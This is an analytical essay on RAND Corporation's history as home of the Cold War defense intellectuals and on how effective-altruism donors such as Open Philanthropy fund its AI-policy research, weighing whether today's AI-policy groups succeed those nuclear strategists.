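# RAND and Donor-Funded Think Tanks in AI Policy as Successors to the Cold War Defense Intellectuals

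## RAND, the defense intellectuals and the donors behind AI policy

RAND is a nonprofit research institute in Santa Monica, California. It began in 1946 as a project of the US Army Air Forces, and in the 1950s its staff developed much of the American theory of nuclear deterrence, the idea that a country can prevent an attack by being able to retaliate. Historians call the civilians who did this work, at RAND and elsewhere, the defense intellectuals. Since 2022 RAND has also become a center of research on the dangers of advanced AI. Part of the money for this research comes from philanthropists tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. The same donors have financed other AI-policy institutes and paid for technical staff in government offices.

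This has prompted comparisons between the role of people who now write about AI and national security and that of RAND's nuclear strategists. The comparison may be sound, or it may rest on little more than a shared connection to RAND. Judging it requires knowing, first, what kind of organization RAND is.

### Think tanks and federally funded research centers

A think tank studies public problems and tries to get its findings to policymakers. Most American think tanks are nonprofits funded by grants, donations and contracts. The label has no legal meaning, and both university institutes and groups close to a political party use it.

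The term "federally funded research and development center" (FFRDC) has a legal meaning. Gallo (2026) counts 41 of them, sponsored by 12 federal agencies, in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report. The government funds each center but a contractor runs it, so many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply. An agency may set one up only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. Most are laboratories, such as Los Alamos, and ten produce studies and advice.

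These centers have two privileges that an ordinary nonprofit lacks. They can see government and company data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, that a normal contractor would not get. Their contracts also run for up to five years, and the sponsoring agency can renew them repeatedly after a review. One Energy Department laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. In exchange, a center must stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its activities fully to its sponsor, and it may not use what it learns to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. An ordinary nonprofit can take on any subject and any funder it likes.

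RAND, a nonprofit, says it operates four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), all of which produce studies on national or homeland security. Gallo notes that the ban on competing for contracts applies to an FFRDC but not to its parent organization. So one part of RAND can do classified work for the Air Force while another accepts a philanthropist's gift. This combination is probably a good part of RAND's appeal to donors, since a new institute could not easily offer it.

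### RAND from the Air Force to social policy

RAND's name is a contraction of "research and development." According to RAND's *Our History*, Project RAND was meant to retain the civilian scientists and engineers who had just helped win the Second World War. The Army Air Forces placed the contract with Douglas Aircraft in 1946, although *RAND Corporation*, a history from the operations research society INFORMS, dates the project to December 1945. The project's first assignment, due in three weeks, produced a design for an artificial satellite in May 1946, eleven years before Sputnik.

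RAND's staff advised the Air Force on aircraft, which made it awkward for them to work inside Douglas, an aircraft maker. RAND became an independent nonprofit in May 1948, with the help of a loan from the Ford Foundation, and took over the Air Force contract from Douglas that November.

Over the next decade RAND's staff developed systems analysis, a way of comparing whole weapons systems or policies by cost and effect under uncertain conditions, and applied it to bombers, bases and air defense. They also built one of the first modern computers in the United States and did some of the earliest research on AI. Six of the twenty chapters in the first scholarly book on AI, published in 1963, had already appeared as RAND reports. The research aimed to make machines that could play chess or translate Russian, and nobody was yet asking what governments should do about such machines.

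A minority of RAND's roughly 500 staff produced the period's famous studies. Jason Matheny, RAND's current president, has read staff memos from the late 1940s to the early 1960s. In 2023 he told Schneider, in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, that many of the writers felt they were producing routine analysis of little relevance.

On July 14, 1966, RAND's trustees voted to end its exclusive focus on military research. RAND traces the change to the Cold War, when US leaders feared that the Soviet Union would exploit poverty and injustice in poorer countries, and researchers who studied those conditions abroad began to see them at home. In 1969, RAND and New York City set up an institute where RAND's analysts worked on nursing shortages and on where to station fire companies. RAND also ran a health insurance experiment with 2,750 families and a ten-year study of housing programs. Some civilian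 projects directly reused military research. RAND had modeled the water flows that a hydrogen bomb off the East Coast would cause, and it later used those models to help the Netherlands plan a storm-surge barrier.

RAND now has eight offices on three continents, and Revelio Labs' *How many employees does The RAND have?* (2026) estimates that it has about 2,090 employees. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year, including $72.6 million from the Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies and $55.7 million from the Air Force, its founding client. The armed services and national security agencies together still paid about $185 million, more than any other group. But a RAND researcher today is as likely to know about Medicare as about missiles, and AI policy is one of dozens of subjects RAND works on.

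### The defense intellectuals

The defense intellectuals were civilian analysts who advised the US government on nuclear strategy from the late 1940s to the 1960s. They came from economics, political science, mathematics and physics. Their habit of asking questions that the armed services had not asked themselves united them more than any doctrine did.

Albert Wohlstetter's team studied what looked like a logistics question, where the Air Force should base its bombers, but also asked what would be left of them if the Soviet Union struck first. Basing bombers closer to the enemy shortens the flight for both sides. A force that an enemy can destroy on the ground does not deter him, and in a crisis it may tempt him to attack. Deterrence depends on the part of the force that would survive and could hit back, which strategists came to call a second-strike force. INFORMS credits the study with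 helping to move American strategic thinking toward this kind of deterrence.

Bernard Brodie studied what purpose military strategy could serve once both sides had plenty of nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them. Herman Kahn considered what would happen if deterrence failed, asking how many people would survive a nuclear war and what civil defense could do for them. Many readers found the question itself indecent. Charles Hitch, an economist, asked how a country should divide a limited budget among weapons, and his 1960 book with Roland McKean argued for weighing costs against benefits throughout defense planning. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961, adopted this approach along with a budgeting system that RAND had designed.

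Generals and ministers listened to the defense intellectuals partly because scientists had contributed radar and the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The Air Force had created RAND to avoid losing such people.

The nature of the weapon mattered more. The United States had used atomic bombs twice, in August 1945, against a country that had none. After the first Soviet test in 1949, strategists had to plan for a war in which both sides could strike, and nobody had ever fought one. An officer's authority normally rests on campaigns that he or his predecessors fought. Without such campaigns to draw on, a general stood on roughly the same footing as a mathematician who could set out his assumptions and work out their consequences.

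The analysts could also make the point in person. Matheny once asked Andrew Marshall, who left RAND to run the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which of RAND's innovations in method had mattered most. Marshall named war games, rather than game theory or deterrence theory, because, as Matheny recounted to Schneider, they got decision makers to notice that their own assumptions were unrealistic. Analysts and decision makers were both afraid, and some RAND employees declined a pension because they did not expect to live to collect it.

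The same lack of experience that let civilians into the field also meant that no one could check their answers. No war tested Wohlstetter's reasoning about bombers, and it is hard to say how much of the long nuclear peace, if any, his studies explain. RAND holds that its theories of deterrence "helped forestall the use of nuclear weapons," which is plausible, but the main evidence is that the weapons were not used.

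### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism took shape around 2010 among philosophers, many of them at Oxford, and donors who wanted to compare charities by their results. To judge how much good another dollar or year of work would do for a cause, its followers consider the size of the problem, how many people already work on it, and whether extra effort would make a difference. This has led much of the movement to favor cheap health measures in poor countries, such as bed nets against malaria.

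Another part of it gives priority to catastrophic risks. The argument is that a disaster that killed everyone alive would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. If those later lives count, there are so many of them that even slightly reducing the chance of such a disaster is worth a great deal. Few people work on the problem, so a newcomer can still make a difference. Advanced AI counts as such a risk, in this view, because people might use it to build weapons of mass destruction, or because its makers might lose control of a system more capable than themselves.

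In RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a profile published when he took over, Matheny said he hoped to be remembered for reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or more. That is one chance in ten billion, which would save less than one life on average among the eight billion people now alive. If the future could hold a hundred trillion people, the same reduction would be worth ten thousand lives. The remark was lighthearted, but this wing of the movement depends on the step from counting living people to counting possible future people. Critics doubt that people who may never exist should count as much as people who do, and that anyone can estimate probabilities so small.

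The largest funder to act on this reasoning is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It grew out of a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to Open Philanthropy's page *RAND Corporation*. That page describes an early project with RAND that was unrelated to AI. In 2014 Vermont was considering legalizing marijuana and had ordered a report on the consequences without funding it, and Good Ventures supported RAND's research.

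Open Philanthropy lists its more recent gifts to RAND under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence," one of several areas in which it makes grants. The organization renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, though older grant records keep the original name. RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, includes Coefficient Giving in its list of donors, along with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk.

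### Frontier models and RAND's new president

These donors worry most about frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A model at the frontier this year will be ordinary in a year or two, and by then others will have built its equal more cheaply.

Security officials care about frontier models because general ability is hard to confine to harmless uses. A model that can find software flaws for its owner to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker, and one that helps a biologist design a vaccine may also be able to provide detailed information about the virus. Private companies build these models, so a government may not learn what a new one can do until it exists. Officials also worry about rivalry with China, because a lead in AI could become a military or economic lead. These concerns conflict, since slowing down to reduce the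 danger might mean falling behind. Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) addressed this dilemma, and its panel also discussed the complaint that talk of existential danger distracts from immediate threats.

RAND has organized itself around the same mixture. Its division for global and emerging risks, described in RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026), includes one center for AI, security and technology, another for research on China, and another for the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work.

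Much of this dates from Jason Matheny's time as RAND's president. On June 7, 2022, RAND (2022) announced that he would succeed Michael Rich, who had led it since 2011. Matheny had founded a think tank on emerging technology at Georgetown University and then worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. The trustees chose him after considering more than 200 candidates, and he took office on July 5 as RAND's sixth president.

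Besides AI, Matheny spoke in the 2022 profile about poverty and chronic illness at home, and about what RAND calls Truth Decay, the shrinking role of facts in public life. On technology, he said that making a virus from scratch cost about $100,000 and developing a vaccine more than $1 billion, which gave the attacker a ten-thousand-to-one advantage that nobody knew how to remove. He recalled that RAND had once built up a deep group of experts on the Soviet Union, and he wanted the same depth on China. RAND (2026) still listed him as president and chief executive on May 26, 2026, when it announced a new head for its National Security Research Division.

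## Who calls AI-policy groups successors of the defense intellectuals, and on what grounds

In June 2023, Matheny talked at length about RAND's early years with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter. But the phrases that most suggest a succession are ChinaTalk's. Schneider and Hauser (2023), in *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*, advertised a discussion of RAND's "tradition of methodological innovation in the shadow of catastrophe." Schneider (2023), in *RAND CEO Jason Matheny Gives a Masterclass on Risk and Organizational Design*, promised "the right and wrong lessons" of the 1950s. Matheny himself made more modest claims, mostly about RAND and its past.

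### RAND's own account

In the part of the interview that Schneider and Hauser published, Matheny was asked how RAND was continuing to invent methods. His main example was decision-making under deep uncertainty, a set of techniques for choosing policies when nobody can put reliable probabilities on what will happen. Researchers disagree about when AI will reach a given level of ability, so an analyst using this approach looks for measures that would help whether the date is near or far. Matheny suggested safety testing and better security at laboratories as examples. He also mentioned the Delphi method, which collects and combines expert judgments in a way that limits groupthink.

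Schneider described the Air Force's early support as something of a blank check. Matheny conceded that unrestricted money now made up a smaller share of RAND's budget, but he said the absolute amount was as large as before or larger, thanks to foundations and some ambitious projects for clients such as the Office of Net Assessment. He didn't want to return to the funding practices of the 1950s. Washington had needed more discipline in its spending after the war, he said, even if closer oversight of contracts had drawbacks for research institutes.

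Matheny was firmer about independence. He told Schneider that a sponsor owns the question but RAND owns the results, and that perhaps a third of the time RAND persuades the sponsor to ask a better question. Wohlstetter's team had similarly widened a question about air bases. Matheny also thought that RAND was probably more influential with more policymakers than in its early years. He gave no evidence for this, and conclusive evidence would be hard to find because RAND now advises on schools and hospitals as well as war.

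His comparison was least favorable to present-day RAND on China. He told Schneider and Hauser that RAND's Soviet program had a little under 100 specialists at its height, while RAND had about 30 on China in 2023. He thought the Soviet program's most important work had probably been on how the Kremlin made decisions. The government paid for plenty of military analysis of China but much less research on China's bureaucracy, so RAND needed flexible funding to study decision-making there in the same way.

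There is reason for some caution about Matheny's claims, because part of his job is to look after RAND's reputation. His claims also concern RAND itself, which is plainly the same institution, with the same name and some of the same clients. Whether today's AI-policy groups succeed the defense intellectuals depends on the role they play, and an institute can continue after it stops playing the role that made it famous.

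### Admirers who think the position is vacant

Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, admires early RAND but doesn't think anyone has replaced it. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), he credits RAND and researchers close to it with the vocabulary that made it possible to govern nuclear weapons. "Crisis stability," for example, means a situation in which neither side has a reason to strike first. He thinks people who work on AI have no such shared terms. He counts at least four meanings of "AI safety," from making a system pursue its intended goals to designing institutions that govern its makers.

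Wallsten considers some obvious candidates for RAND's old role: the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded at Georgetown; GovAI, a research group with roots in Oxford; and parts of RAND itself. He writes that all of them do valuable work, but on separate parts of the problem, with different missions and short grants. He proposes a new institute of about fourteen resident scholars with $12 million a year, supported by an endowment that the donor could never take back. He argues that it would not need access to AI companies' models because it would study how companies and governments behave, just as Wohlstetter and the economist Thomas Schelling developed deterrence theory without access to enriched uranium.

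Wallsten is proposing a new institute, so he has a reason to find fault with the existing ones. But his complaint about short grants is easy to check, and he acknowledges that early RAND's analysts assumed people behave rationally, which contributed to disastrous misjudgments in Vietnam, and that RAND had enormous influence without democratic oversight. He also admits that nobody can know whether the same concepts would have emerged without RAND.

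Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution and Henry Kissinger's biographer, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that "we desperately need someone of Kissinger's intellectual breadth and depth" to write the AI equivalent of Kissinger's 1957 book on nuclear weapons. That book explained that an enemy might not believe a threat of all-out nuclear war because the risk of destroying everyone was too high. Academic theorists never accepted Kissinger's own answer, a limited nuclear war, but Ferguson says it still became an integral part of NATO's plans for defending Europe.

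### The comparison as an accusation

Critics of AI experts have drawn a less admirable set of Cold War predecessors from the work of Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *Strange Stability*, Wilson charges that the scientists who advised the government and warned the public about the arms race were also developing weapons for private companies and federal projects, which gave them a financial reason to keep the race going. Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) quotes his view that these advisers "wore a progressive face" while they protected existing arrangements and closed off more radical change.

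J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology and society, applied the book to AI the following summer. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, retells the book's story of Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, physicists who became famous for opposing a weapon in *Scientific American*. Their first draft had supported the weapon, but the magazine's editors steered them toward the opposite conclusion. Later scientists saw the two men as models of independence, unaware that both had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

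Matias wonders whether well-funded people who warn of an AI apocalypse want to re-create the military-industrial complex and the job security that came with it. He also thinks industry insiders can steer policy by defining "safety," as Cold War experts did by defining "stability." He acknowledges that his own call for independent evaluators is also an argument about money.

Wilson worked from private letters and financial records. Matias has nothing comparable for AI, and he names no think tank. The physicists Wilson studied also took money from firms that made weapons, whereas a foundation that supports AI research may or may not have anything to gain from the research's conclusions. Applying the accusation to RAND or CSET would need evidence about particular funders.

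*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) treats the Cold War as a standard that AI policy has failed to meet, so it too criticizes AI experts, but for resembling the defense intellectuals too little. Analysts of nuclear systems helped establish how much risk a society would accept, and engineers still judge defense systems and other safety-critical technology against those limits. Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI, although the paper holds that the acceptable level of harm to human life is a matter for democratic debate.

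### Kaplan and Kuklick on the original strategists

Admirers and critics alike tend to assume that the Cold War experts mattered. Historians disagree about how much the ones at RAND did.

Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) credits the defense intellectuals with great influence. His *Scientists At War*, in American Heritage, tells part of the same story by following one RAND study. In 1951 the physicist Ernst Plesset learned that a hydrogen bomb looked feasible. He persuaded RAND's president to have an analysis of its implications ready when the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos announced the news. Plesset recruited Hitch, Brodie and a missile expert, Jim Lipp. They drew circles showing the damage from bombs of different sizes, laid them over maps, and found that fifty-five of the largest bombs would wipe out the fifty biggest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people within minutes.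 Lipp calculated that using the bomb on European battlefields would kill nearly two million people even under the best circumstances, and after three weeks he left the project.

In March 1952 Plesset briefed the secretaries of defense and state, and a RAND vice-president briefed President Truman. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who had opposed the bomb, then changed his mind. American Heritage credits the briefings with helping to build support for going ahead, though in January 1950 Truman had already ordered work on the bomb to continue. From the same circles, Brodie had meanwhile drawn the more radical conclusion that an exchange of such weapons would be national suicide, so bombing targets inside the Soviet Union no longer had a purpose. Officials welcomed the part of the study that favored a new weapon, but few took in the part that undermined the Air Force's main mission.

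Kaplan's larger claim is about the 1960s, when McNamara made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller and put another RAND analyst, Alain Enthoven, in charge of systems analysis. Kaplan writes that for the first few years McNamara adopted their ideas completely. RAND alumni still held high positions in the early 1980s, when two of them helped write Pentagon guidance on fighting a prolonged nuclear war. But Kaplan adds that their influence was limited, because leaders drew back whenever they considered applying the theories in a real crisis.

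Bruce Kuklick, a historian at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that the strategists' ideas mostly justified what politicians had decided on other grounds. According to a review of the book in *Origins*, Eisenhower disliked abstract theory, and even the Air Force generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they supported a bigger budget. Kuklick argues in an op-ed, *Presidents often lean on intellectuals for advice*, that intellectuals often gave policymakers excuses, or "fictions" to make a policy meaningful to the public, and that in some administrations they had little effect on policy at all.

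Kuklick's *Blind Oracles* opens with Walt Rostow, an economist who seemed to have every advantage. At the end of 1961 Kennedy put him in charge of policy planning at the State Department, and Rostow wrote a paper setting out a general doctrine for American foreign policy. According to the book's introduction, reproduced by Barnes & Noble, McNamara's civilian strategists said the paper should be thrown away, and a White House official called it "bean soup." McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, objected to the whole idea because he saw no strategy apart from the decisions of the president and the people around him. Kuklick does grant real influence to a few intellectuals, such as Kissinger, but they understood how power worked.

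Kaplan's story of the hydrogen bomb fits Kuklick's argument fairly well, since most officials took from RAND what suited them. Acheson's change of mind fits it less well, as does McNamara's Pentagon, where former RAND analysts controlled the budget and could do more than justify other people's choices. Kuklick's argument is strongest for the 1950s, which are also the years RAND's admirers like to recall.

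The dispute affects which groups count as successors. If Kaplan is right, a group that publishes thoughtful studies but never changes a decision has not taken up the defense intellectuals' role. If Kuklick is right, that group may still resemble them closely, provided that officials use its studies to defend what they already meant to do. In that case, showing that a think tank had little influence would not refute the comparison.

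### Five tests of the claim

The claim that AI-policy groups are successors of the defense intellectuals is easier to judge in five parts: who funds the analysts, how they get into office, what methods they use, how they affect decisions, and to whom they answer. Each part is a test of whether today's groups resemble the defense intellectuals, and a resemblance is not necessarily a good thing.

Early RAND depended on a broad contract with the Air Force, which would use its advice. An AI-policy group's funding would match this most closely if it came as long-term, open-ended support from the agencies the group advises. Private donors might still count if they gave researchers similar freedom and, like the Air Force, had their own stake in the answers. Budgets, contracts and grant agreements would show how closely a group's funding matches RAND's. Short grants for topics chosen by the donor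 would count against a match, as would reliance on donors who want the research mainly to influence someone else.

Hitch and Enthoven entered the Pentagon because a new secretary of defense wanted people with their skills, and he gave them authority over budgets and weapons. A group today would pass this test if officials chose its analysts for their work and gave them government jobs with comparable power. If an outside organization selects the analysts and pays their salaries, or if the jobs are junior, their route into office differs from Hitch and Enthoven's. Appointment records and job descriptions are the relevant evidence.

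An AI study shares the defense intellectuals' method if, like systems analysis, it compares alternatives and sets out its assumptions, so that a reader who disputes one can see how the answer would change. A war game for decision makers would also count. A shared interest in catastrophe is not enough. A report that turns expert opinion into recommendations without weighing alternatives does not qualify, even if RAND publishes it.

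Kaplan and Kuklick disagree about how the original defense intellectuals affected decisions, so there are two standards for judging their successors. Kaplan's requires signs that officials would have acted differently without the research, such as a change of position after a briefing or a change in a draft after an analyst commented on it. Advice that officials followed against the interests of whoever paid for it would be especially good evidence. Kuklick's requires only that officials used the research to defend a decision, even if the study appeared afterward. Research that officials neither followed nor cited fails both standards. A group that drafted the rules itself would exceed both, since it would have more direct power than most of RAND's analysts had before they took government jobs. RAND's part in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is an obvious case to examine.

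The baseline for accountability is low if Wallsten is right that RAND had its influence without democratic oversight. Early RAND answered to the Air Force, which answered to Congress, but much of its work was secret, so voters could not judge it. A group today would match this if it shaped policy while Congress and the public knew little about its research, its funding or its contacts with officials. It could differ from RAND by being more open, with public studies, a full list of donors and enforced rules on conflicts of interest. It could also differ by answering to fewer people than RAND did, since Congress could at least cut the Air Force's budget but has no such power over a private donor.

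## How the work was paid for then and now

A government agency that wants a study from RAND usually signs a contract for it. According to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the 2025 fiscal year, the contract sets out the work, its stages and the date of the final report, and RAND bills the agency for its costs as the work proceeds. RAND adds a share of its overhead at rates negotiated with the Defense Contract Management Agency, and government auditors check the bills.

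This protects taxpayers, but it suits questions that an agency can describe in advance. A researcher with a different question has to persuade a client to ask it or find money elsewhere. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine what it studies, and that it relies on philanthropy for questions "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients.

A philanthropic grant can be nearly as specific as a contract. In 2014 Good Ventures gave RAND $103,000 for its study of marijuana legalization in Vermont. RAND's lead researcher thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000, and the state had found $20,000, so the grant covered the difference. The donors knew the study's subject and deadline. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* considers whether cheaper researchers could have done the job and calls RAND's rates "fairly high."

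With a discretionary gift, the donor lets the institution's head decide how to spend the money, perhaps within a broad field. RAND's president can use such a gift to hire people before anyone knows exactly what they will study, or to start a training program that no agency would order. If the results are poor, the donor's main remedy is to withhold future gifts.

### The Air Force contract and the Ford Foundation

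RAND's early contract with the Air Force was more like a discretionary gift than like most of RAND's contracts today, because it called for research on air warfare in general rather than specific studies. In the first years, it also paid for nearly all of RAND's work. By fiscal year 2025, the Air Force supplied only about 12 percent of RAND's revenue.

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in World War II, wanted RAND to be free of government bureaucracy. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, he gave RAND's 200 researchers wide latitude to work on subjects as different as aerodynamics and psychology. Schneider said in his interview with Matheny that this latitude had attracted Albert Wohlstetter, who was shocked to find RAND publishing papers on geometry.

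Matheny said RAND offered some freedom to do basic research partly to recruit very good researchers, who wanted it. RAND wanted them to work on problems that mattered to policymakers, and many of those problems turned out to be interesting in their own right. By his account, the Air Force tolerated some work on geometry because the same researchers were useful for thinking about bombers.

RAND needed its own money before it could leave Douglas Aircraft in 1948, and the Ford Foundation provided it. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, Ford made RAND an interest-free loan and guaranteed another from a private bank, which together gave RAND $1 million in operating capital. Elsewhere, the organization says that Ford's loan alone was $1 million and that the guarantee was additional. One million dollars in 1948 is about $13 million in 2025 dollars.

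RAND needed the cash even though it had a client. A contractor usually pays its staff first and bills the client afterward, so a new one can run out of money even when it has plenty of work. RAND still has this problem on a larger scale. At the end of September 2025, clients owed it about $71 million for work it had already done, and it had a $75 million line of credit in case it ran short.

Ford's second contribution is closer to what donors do for RAND now. The Philanthropy Roundtable says Ford expanded the loan in 1952 so that RAND could diversify its research. A critic quoted by SourceWatch, a wiki about interest groups, says Ford gave RAND $1 million that year. The accounts disagree about whether this was a loan or a gift, but either way a private foundation was helping RAND do research the Air Force had not ordered. The same critic complains that RAND's chairman was also president of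 the Ford Foundation at the time.

Philanthropy funded RAND from the start, and the donor and the institute had close ties. The Ford Foundation paid for RAND's independence and later for some variety in its research, but it did not choose RAND's main subject. The Air Force paid for the work on air power and nuclear war that made RAND famous.

Foundations remained a modest source of RAND's income for decades. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*, a profile from around 2020, reports that the MacArthur Foundation gave RAND $6.7 million between 1989 and 2014 for research on subjects including international security and housing. The Carnegie Corporation gave $4.9 million between 2014 and 2019. Federal agencies then supplied about 83 percent of RAND's $357 million in revenue. The profile puts the foundations' share at roughly 9 percent, but the $21 million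 it lists for them is only about 6 percent of that revenue.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts since 2023

Open Philanthropy made its first AI gift to RAND, of $5.5 million, in April 2023, nine months after Matheny became president. Matheny had discretion over the money and put it into a technology policy training program and a fund for research that policymakers need on emerging technology and security.

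Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* justifies the gift in a few lines. Open Philanthropy had been impressed by Matheny's work at Georgetown, in the White House and at IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, and it thought RAND could use the money well. The donors were relying on Matheny's judgment and had no particular study to assess, so their justification has no discussion of costs and alternatives like the Vermont grant's.

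Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October, almost twice the earlier amount and more than MacArthur had given in 25 years. The table lists the gifts through May 2025, all of them for Matheny to allocate.

| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; research fund on emerging technology and security |
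| May 2023 | About $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training and research fund, as before; RAND's graduate school; a new center for research on China |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and research fund |
| May 2024 | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
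| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

The biosecurity figures are less certain than the others. The $10 million for 2023 is a press total of $15.5 million minus the April AI gift. Open Philanthropy describes a biosecurity gift of $14 million, which may be a second gift or the same one after an increase. Biosecurity therefore received either $14 million or about $24 million.

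The six AI gifts total $32 million. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the two from 2023 and those in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Open Philanthropy says his colleague Trevor Levin recommended the $6 million that Matheny allocated to the Technology and Security Policy Center. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the $5 million gift of July 2024 among its related grants.

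Matheny used some of the $32 million, from two of the gifts, for the graduate school and the China center rather than for AI research. He thought the government neglected research on Chinese decision-making, and a discretionary gift let him fund it without waiting for an agency to agree.

It is harder to tell how much discretion Matheny had in practice. Good Ventures gives the purpose of the April 2023 gift as "fellowships and research on emerging technology," which is also how he chose to spend it. Someone may have written that description after he decided, or he and the donors may have discussed his plans first, which would be normal for a gift of this size. Either way, the donors knew roughly what he would do with the later gifts because they had seen how he spent the earlier ones.

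Researchers seem to have gained some of this freedom too. In 2023 Matheny told Schneider about a new Technology and Security Policy Fellowship, whose fellows could decide how to spend about 80 percent of their time. The rest would go to policy analysis for officials, such as an assistant secretary of defense. The fellowship is probably part of the training program that Open Philanthropy's gifts support. If so, RAND was using freedom to recruit people who might otherwise have gone to a university, as it had with Wohlstetter's generation.

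The Air Force bought RAND's advice for its own use, while Open Philanthropy, which buys no weapons and writes no regulations, funds research to give government officials better information. Its support has also come in separate gifts, some only a month or a few months apart, whereas early RAND could count on a continuing program. A RAND president who expects to need another gift next year has less freedom than the word "discretionary" suggests, even if the donor never asks for anything.

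According to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*, Jaan Tallinn gave the center $1 million in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for donors concerned about catastrophic risk, and matching money added $22,000. This grant is narrower because Matheny can't move it to the China center or the graduate school, but it is for general support, so the policy center can still decide which projects to spend it on.

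### Why press and Senate totals differ

Two figures for Open Philanthropy's support of RAND have circulated since late 2023, and they count different gifts. One is $15.5 million, given in DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* and rounded to $15 million by Liberty Nation, a conservative site. The $15.5 million fits the April 2023 gift for AI plus $10 million for biosecurity, and leaves out the October gift.

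In a 2024 letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, put the gifts at $16 million. His footnote cites the AI gifts of April and October 2023, which add up to that amount, but the total leaves out gifts for biosecurity.

Each figure is accurate for the gifts it covers, but neither is the total for 2023. The three gifts together come to about $26 million. The press reports and the letter each omitted a gift of $10 million or more, so the half-million-dollar difference between their figures does not show that RAND's support grew in the time between them.

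### How much of RAND's work the gifts pay for

Under Matheny, RAND had revenue of more than $350 million in 2023, and that year's two AI gifts came to less than 5 percent of it. The comparison is slightly imprecise because RAND's fiscal year starts on October 1 and the two gifts fell in different fiscal years. The 2024 fiscal year allows a better comparison because four of the AI gifts arrived in it. They total $24 million, or 4.7 percent of the $510.7 million that RAND's audited accounts show for the year.

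Open Philanthropy's support mattered more to RAND than its 5 percent share of funding suggests, because most of the other 95 percent paid for work that clients had already ordered. A fairer comparison is with other money that RAND can direct as it likes. In the 2024 fiscal year, RAND drew $8.4 million from an investment fund of about $200 million that its trustees control. Open Philanthropy's AI gifts that year were nearly three times that withdrawal, so they made a great difference to a president who wanted to start something new.

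RAND does not publish a budget for its AI research, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly what share of it the gifts cover. In the 2024 fiscal year, RAND spent about $465 million and had around 2,000 employees, or about $230,000 per employee, including offices and overhead. At that rate, the $32 million in gifts would support roughly 55 people from April 2023 to September 2025, nearly twice the number of China specialists RAND had in 2023.

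This estimate is probably too high for AI alone, because Matheny also spent money on China and the graduate school. Fellows may also cost less than senior researchers, so the money could support more people. Still, the gifts could have paid for most of a new research center. Federal agencies also commission AI studies from RAND, so Open Philanthropy likely funds a smaller share of RAND's AI work overall than of its work on catastrophic risks, which agencies were slower to commission.

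RAND as a whole does not depend on Open Philanthropy, but its AI policy researchers probably did in 2023 and 2024, when few other donors were offering them comparable sums. People who disagree about whether RAND depends on Open Philanthropy may be asking about different things, some about the institution and others about these researchers.

### New donors and a federal squeeze

RAND's finances changed more in the fiscal year ending September 2025 than in Matheny's first two years. According to the audited accounts, income from contracts and grants stayed about the same while donations nearly tripled.

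| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | $426.5 million | $426.2 million |
| Contributions from donors | $32.7 million | $96.7 million |
| Total expenses | $464.5 million | $544.4 million |

Open Philanthropy's listed gifts account for little of the increase, because only the $2.5 million of May 2025 falls in that fiscal year. Open Philanthropy may have made later or unlisted gifts, since RAND still counted it as a donor in October 2026, but other donors had clearly become important.

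One new source was the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund large charitable projects. In October 2024 it raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million, which presumably leaves about $21 million for RAND. If RAND counted all $21 million in fiscal 2025, it would account for a third of the increase in donations.

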